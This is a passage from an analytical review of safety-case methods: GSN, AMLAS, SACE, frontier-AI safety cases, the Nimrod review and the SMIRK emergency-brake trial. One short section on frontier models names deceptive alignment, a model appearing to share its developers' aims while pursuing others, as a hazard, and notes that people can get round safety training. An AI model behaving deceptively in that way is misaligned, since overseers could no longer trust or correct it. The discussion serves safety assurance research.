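In Stage 2, the developer must make "correct position" measurable. An object detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each object it finds. The requirement is therefore that each box be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that could contain the whole pedestrian. If the smallest box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, the detector's box can be at most 44 by 110.

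The new wording is easy to test, but it covers only part of the original. A detector that never drew a box would satisfy it, so the developer needs another requirement for missed pedestrians. Someone also has to justify the 10% limit by showing that a larger error could lead the car to misjudge where a person is standing. Domain experts can review the limit, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector just meets it.

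The 2025 paper uses stop signs instead, and carries the example through all six stages. When a stop sign is within 80 metres on the car's path, the detector must find it in 95% of video frames. The chance of reporting a nonexistent sign must be below 1% per frame, and reported positions must be within 1.2 metres of the true ones. Paterson and colleagues translate all three into one requirement, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This standard score combines how many objects a detector finds, how many of its reports are right, and how well its boxes fit the objects.

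They say that the developer must justify the threshold by showing that it satisfies all three original requirements. A threshold of 0.90 would probably not pass, because a detector that found 92% of the signs, with accurate boxes and no false alarms, would score about 0.92 and still miss the 95% target. The numbers are only illustrative, but a reviewer should look for this kind of mismatch in Stage 2.

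The detector must also keep its score across different levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. In Stage 3 the developer has to collect images of every viable combination. The published ranges give

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, before removing any that can't occur. In the example, there are too few images of heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones. The photographs come from Germany, so the team also has to remove signs that don't exist on British roads.

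Stage 4 starts from a network that a team has already trained for a self-driving truck. Training produces many candidate models that meet the requirements. The developer picks one by weighing missed signs against false alarms, then records the reasons for the choice.

For Stage 5, people independent of the developers test the chosen model on images the developers have never seen, deliberately including difficult ones such as partly hidden signs in fog and poor light. Mathematical proof can sometimes add to the tests by showing that changing a given image by less than a certain amount won't change the model's answer. These proof techniques were still too slow for many industrial networks in 2025, and a small change in pixel values doesn't always correspond to anything meaningful on the road.

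In Stage 6 the car's computer needs a lighter version of the software, which stores the weights less precisely. This could make the model worse, so the team repeats the verification on the car's own hardware. The developer also has to plan to monitor the model's performance in service and any changes in the world that might make the original requirements wrong.

### What AMLAS kept and what it added

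Much of AMLAS would be familiar to someone who had used York's software patterns. The developer fills in blanks, attaches descriptions of the system and its environment as context, and traces every requirement back to a hazard. Stage 1 includes an explicit assumption that the system's safety engineers have given the component the right requirements. Support for that assumption has to come from the safety case for the whole system rather than from AMLAS.

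The claims about data and learning are new. They are needed because the data now define much of what a specification would have defined, and flawed data can make the system behave wrongly even without a programming error.

AMLAS also accepts evidence that York had been wary of. Kurd and Kelly wanted to analyse a network's internal workings, and York's software researchers preferred direct evidence about a product to evidence that its developers had followed a good process. In AMLAS, tests usually provide the main evidence about the model, and the claims that the developer chose a suitable type of model and trained it properly rest on the development log. This is probably unavoidable with networks that nobody can interpret, but it leaves the 2003 objection to test performance only partly answered. Choosing test cases for their danger is better than relying on an overall error rate, but it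 still can't reveal a failure that nobody thought to test for.

The method is mainly for offline supervised learning, in which the model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before deployment. That was the compromise Kurd and Kelly had suggested. Paterson and colleagues say that other kinds of machine learning, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, need further work. They add in a footnote that they are not primarily concerned with generative AI such as large language models. They also list as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify the desired properties of data on safety grounds, both of which Stages 2 and 3 depend on.

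### SACE and the whole system

A car can have an excellent pedestrian detector and still be dangerous, for instance if it decides to overtake at a crossing. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues) argues that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but that engineers have to supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. York's guidance for doing this for the whole system is Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE), which AAIP issued in July 2022. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) revised it modestly, mostly in the verification stage.

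SACE has eight stages. In the first four, engineers define where and how the system will operate, identify hazardous scenarios, specify how the system must behave to control them, and derive safety requirements. In the next two, they trace those requirements through the design and look for hazardous failures that the design could cause. The last two cover operation outside the intended conditions and verification of the whole system. SACE provides the safety requirements that engineers assume are correct when they use AMLAS.

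The most distinctive part of the argument is a split near the top. One goal is that the system is sufficiently safe within its defined operating context, and another is that it remains sufficiently safe outside it. For example, the developers of a delivery robot designed for dry pavements have to show that, if it starts to snow, the robot can recognise that conditions have changed, can hand over control or change mode safely, and has a strategy for keeping risk to a minimum in the meantime. Stating that nobody should use the robot in snow would not be enough.

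SACE covers work done before deployment, for one autonomous system at a time. It also assumes that an acceptable definition of "sufficiently safe" exists. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that such a definition can be hard to reach, since people may tolerate less risk from an autonomous system than from a conventional one, and autonomy may introduce new risks while removing old ones. They leave the legal and ethical questions to separate guidance.

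York brought those questions into the safety case in 2025 with the BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) Argument. "Balanced" means considering safety together with other ethical issues, such as privacy and equity. In the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's announcement, McDermid described the argument as a step towards integrating methods such as SACE and AMLAS. According to the University of York's *The BIG Argument*, it also covers systems that use frontier and general-purpose AI models.

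### Models with no fixed use

General-purpose models are hard to fit into this approach. York's definition of a safety case refers to a particular use in a particular setting, and both AMLAS and SACE begin by describing that use and setting. The developer of a large language model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to advise on drug doses.

AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute have taken up safety cases for the most capable models since 2024. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of this work for concentrating on deployment. In these cases, a developer tests the finished model, finds no sufficiently dangerous behaviour, and argues that it is safe to release. They point out that aerospace engineers argue that an engine is safe by citing the decisions they made throughout its development as well as test flights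 without a crash.

Their own GSN example has the top goal "Frontier AI System does not lead to catastrophic impact", which specifies neither a use nor an environment. The argument is instead organised around two hazardous events: the model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it is deceptively aligned, meaning it appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each event, the developer gives evidence of controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

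For weapons, the reasoning might start with the training data, which contain relevant information and are too large to clean completely. Further training on human preferences makes the model less likely to reveal that information, but people can get round this training. The developer therefore adds another safeguard, such as training the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person or organisation then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

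Starting from harms is sensible when the setting is unknown, but the argument is only as complete as the list of harms. Feakins and colleagues offer their two events as examples and say it is currently unclear which events a developer should include. They also note that few established standards exist for deriving safety requirements.

Their treatment of extreme risks is less convincing. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the harm would appear infinitely severe, and they suggest that the ALARP principle helps. But ALARP lets a company stop reducing a risk only when the cost of going further is disproportionate, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. Someone would have to limit the value of preventing the catastrophe, or use a different rule.

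*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical difficulty. Many organisations build their products on a language model that another company controls and can change without telling them. AMLAS calls for fresh assurance whenever a component is updated, but a hospital or a car maker can't repeat its tests after an update it doesn't know about.

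## Is there evidence that these arguments make systems safer?

Engineers have adopted York's methods widely, which suggests that they find them useful but is very weak evidence that the methods prevent accidents. Most of the adoption figures come from a history of GSN that the University of York submitted to the national research assessment in 2013. By then Adelard, a London consultancy, had licensed its argument-drawing tool to 3,000 users, most of whom worked in GSN. Adelard also reported that 75% of UK military aircraft had a GSN-based safety case. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, required GSN arguments in safety case reports. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems, cites Kelly's thesis in its guidance and mentions GSN as a suitable technique.

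These figures are more than a decade old, and the University of York had an incentive to make its impact look large. In 2025 Hawkins still called GSN the most commonly used notation for safety arguments, but gave no numbers. The university also wrote that the public benefits from GSN through safer systems, but offered no accident data. Wide use doesn't show that safety cases work, because a defence ministry can require one for every aircraft whether or not they do.

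### The Nimrod accident

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod MR2 XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and Safety Cases*, attributed the fire to fuel leaking onto hot pipes. It started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no automatic fire suppression.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team drew up the Nimrod's safety case, with the defence company QinetiQ in an independent role. The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the loss of Nimrod XV230. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. He also concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if the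 people responsible had prepared the safety case with proper skill and care.

Both supporters and critics of safety cases cite this verdict. Hawkins uses it to support the view that safety cases are crucial when engineers use them well. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "Paperwork Culture", in which people spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. The two readings are compatible. A competent study of where fuel could leak and what it could touch might well have saved the aircraft, but engineers can do such a study without writing a safety case. We also can't infer from one accident how often requiring safety cases produces good ones.

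Haddon-Cave approved of GSN as a way to structure complex arguments, but criticised oversized GSN charts, since a reader can overlook a missing hazard in a huge diagram as easily as in a thick report. He wanted safety cases to become "Risk Cases", which, according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on documents. He also noted that there was little practical guidance on how to construct a safety case. York had been teaching GSN to engineers since 1995, but that guidance had evidently not reached everyone who needed it.

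### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Her main objection, in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011), is that they invite confirmation bias, because an engineer whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is and ignore evidence that it isn't. Kelly's six-step method is open to this objection because the engineer starts with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and then looks for support. Leveson also complained that companies often write the safety case after the design is finished, when it is too late for the safety case to change anything.

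*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) went further, citing research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Others thought Leveson's worry was overdone. In a 2014 post to the System Safety Mailing List, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, because anyone who assesses a manufacturer's evidence could come to think like the manufacturer. But civil aviation relies heavily on detailed standards, so if its assessors really are less biased, that might favour standards over safety cases.

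York's first answer predates Leveson's paper. In 2007 Habli and Kelly distinguished a safety case, meaning the reasoning and evidence, from the diagram or report that depicts it. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about paperwork, but it does little about confirmation bias, which affects what engineers look for before they draw anything. If the distinction is used too freely, no accident could ever count against the method, because every bad safety case could be dismissed as not a real one.

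The 2021 version of the GSN standard addresses this more directly, with a notation for recording challenges. A reviewer draws a dashed arrow from a counter-argument, or from contrary evidence, to the part of the argument it disputes. A cross marks any part that the challenge defeats. In an example from Hawkins, the goal is that the engineers have identified all threats to a system, and the support includes a structured brainstorm and a register of threats. Someone then identifies a threat that isn't in the register, which defeats the goal. If the engineers can show that this threat is unrealistic where the system operates, they defeat the challenge and the goal stands again. A reviewer can also challenge the arrow between a goal and its evidence, for instance when a test report is accurate but doesn't establish the goal.

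The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group leaves experts to judge how far a defeat spreads. For example, if a goal rests on a product analysis, a process review and a record of field use, and the field record turns out to be wrong, the goal may survive with weaker support. Authors can also leave challenges in a finished safety case to show doubts they have accepted.

Sceptics can record objections in Goal Structuring Notation, but nothing in the notation requires anyone to look for them. If a diagram contains no challenges, the reader can't tell whether the argument is sound or whether nobody looked for flaws.

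Hawkins tried to close this gap in 2025. In his method, the developer stops after adding each level of the argument, lists the serious challenges to it and decides how to deal with them. Independent reviewers examine the result later. His example is an insulin pump whose hazard log contains low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. While looking for challenges, the developer finds a report that patients can be allergic to the materials of such pumps, and adds this as a fourth hazard. This is a better answer to Leveson because it makes looking for problems part of the developer's job. The method still depends on people finding fault with their own work, and the pump example illustrates it without testing it.

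### York's own doubts

In *Safety Cases*, a 2021 paper partly funded by AAIP, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins of York warned that the field risked a "crisis of legitimacy". They found a great deal of research on how to structure, review and automate safety cases, but almost none on whether safety cases are worth the money and effort compared with other safety work.

The main earlier study was a 2017 NASA report by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill on whether assurance cases work. Habli and colleagues took seven claims from it:

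1. Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
2. They are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone.
3. They allocate responsibility better than earlier practice did.
4. They organise information more effectively than conventional methods.
5. They address modern certification problems.
6. They offer an efficient route to certification compared with other approaches.
7. They are a practical and robust way to establish due diligence.

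None of the seven claims is that assurance cases reduce accidents. The first is hard to disprove because anyone can call an unsuccessful case unsuitable. The evidence came from published literature, very little of it systematic, and from interviews about people's own experience. Habli and colleagues also considered reports of large projects that had used safety cases successfully, such as the Channel Tunnel, but judged the reports to be little more than detailed anecdotes.

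Related research has the same weakness. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 NASA report, found that people who propose ways to calculate confidence in an argument seldom test their methods with controlled experiments or historical studies. They usually present an example in which the calculation gives a plausible answer.

Habli and colleagues did not conclude that safety cases are useless. Researchers have not shown that most other safety activities work either, because accidents are so rare. Suppose a type of aircraft has one serious accident per ten million flying hours, and better safety arguments would halve that rate. A fleet that flies a million hours has about a 90% chance of no accident at the old rate and a 95% chance at the new one. An accident-free record would therefore be very weak evidence that the arguments had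 helped.

They therefore proposed studying how a safety case might make a system safer. Writing one has some effect, if only because it takes money from other safety work, so they wanted researchers to compare rival theories, including theories that safety cases do harm. Their example is a study of aircraft software that compares three ways of justifying safety: a GSN safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the documents that the aviation software standard DO-178C calls for. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to learn whether engineers understood and controlled software hazards better. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation.

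Habli and colleagues suggested two hypotheses for such a study to test: that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make very little difference for conventional wheel-braking software, and that it would reduce the number of safety events for software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself. The second is close to the reasoning behind AAIP, that explicit arguments matter most where the technology is new and experience is limited. The researchers thought the full study would be expensive and were unsure that industry would pay for it, so they recommended case studies inside companies as a more practical start.

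Four years later, Hawkins still described practice as mixed, with many more examples of ineffective safety cases than of good ones, though this was an expert's impression rather than a count.

### Trying out AMLAS

Two groups tested AMLAS, York's method for assuring machine learning, in 2022. One was a healthcare team led by NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body in England. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's three one-hour online workshops with each of two manufacturers. One manufacturer had a system that helps radiologists read mammograms, and the other had one that identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care so that staff can coach them.

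Both manufacturers accepted starting from the safety of the whole system, and already did much of the work set out in AMLAS. But they mostly inferred safety from performance scores. Neither set safety requirements for its data or explicitly derived the model's requirements from the hazards of the wider system. One said that engineers want to deploy models and might see safety as extra work that takes them away from their core role.

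Laher and colleagues also found gaps in AMLAS. They wanted more detail on monitoring and changing a model after deployment, a clearer role for clinicians and hospitals, and an explicit check for unfair performance across patient groups. They concluded that the method suits healthcare if York adds guidance for the sector. The review shows where AMLAS differs from current practice, but it discusses the method rather than using it to produce a safety case. AAIP also funded the review, and Habli was a co-author.

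The other group, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), built a complete safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, they describe two years of work with Swedish companies on SMIRK, an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. They believed this was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its authors, although York's researchers gave them a workshop. SMIRK's radar detects objects on a collision course. When one is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks whether the camera image contains a pedestrian. A second network, the "safety cage", rejects images that differ too much from the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for a traffic cone.

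AMLAS calls for 34 artefacts, including requirements, data sets, logs, test results and arguments. Borg and colleagues published all of them for SMIRK. The safety case was large even though SMIRK handles only one object at a time on a simulated country road.

Engineers who had not helped develop the model tested it on 208,884 new images. The table shows two of the requirements, with and without the safety cage.

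| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The model failed the first requirement on its own but met it with the safety cage. But the cage also raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. The system still passed because the limit for misses was loose.

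Readers can also work out from the published results who was missed. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 were images of men, 203 of children and 13 of women. Perhaps the safety cage wrongly classified one of the simulated male figures as unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues' log of known errors includes problems with distant children, partly hidden pedestrians and the safety cage at close range, but not this disparity. Publishing a complete safety case lets outsiders find weaknesses like this one, which the requirements didn't catch.

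The team then tested the complete braking system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. They chose these from 2,430 possible combinations so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, occurred at least once. A failure that occurs only when three particular conditions combine could therefore go undetected. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres ahead ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car had hardly slowed when it hit them. All 25 still counted as passes because the requirement was only to start braking when a collision was imminent.

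SMIRK never braked for the wrong object in simulation, but the only non-pedestrian objects scripted into the tests were spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. This limits what the result shows about real roads, which have dogs, bins and plastic bags. Borg and colleagues acknowledged that their simulated data had too little variety in these objects. They also had trouble agreeing on what the test scores meant, because a badly drawn box around a real pedestrian counts as a "false positive". The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, and warned that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

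SMIRK is good evidence that other engineers can complete the AMLAS process and produce something that outsiders can check. It can't show that AMLAS prevents accidents, because SMIRK has never been on a road and nobody built a version without AMLAS for comparison. A simulator would at least make that comparison practical. A second team could build the same braking system by its usual methods, and researchers could then test both versions in all 2,430 scenarios.
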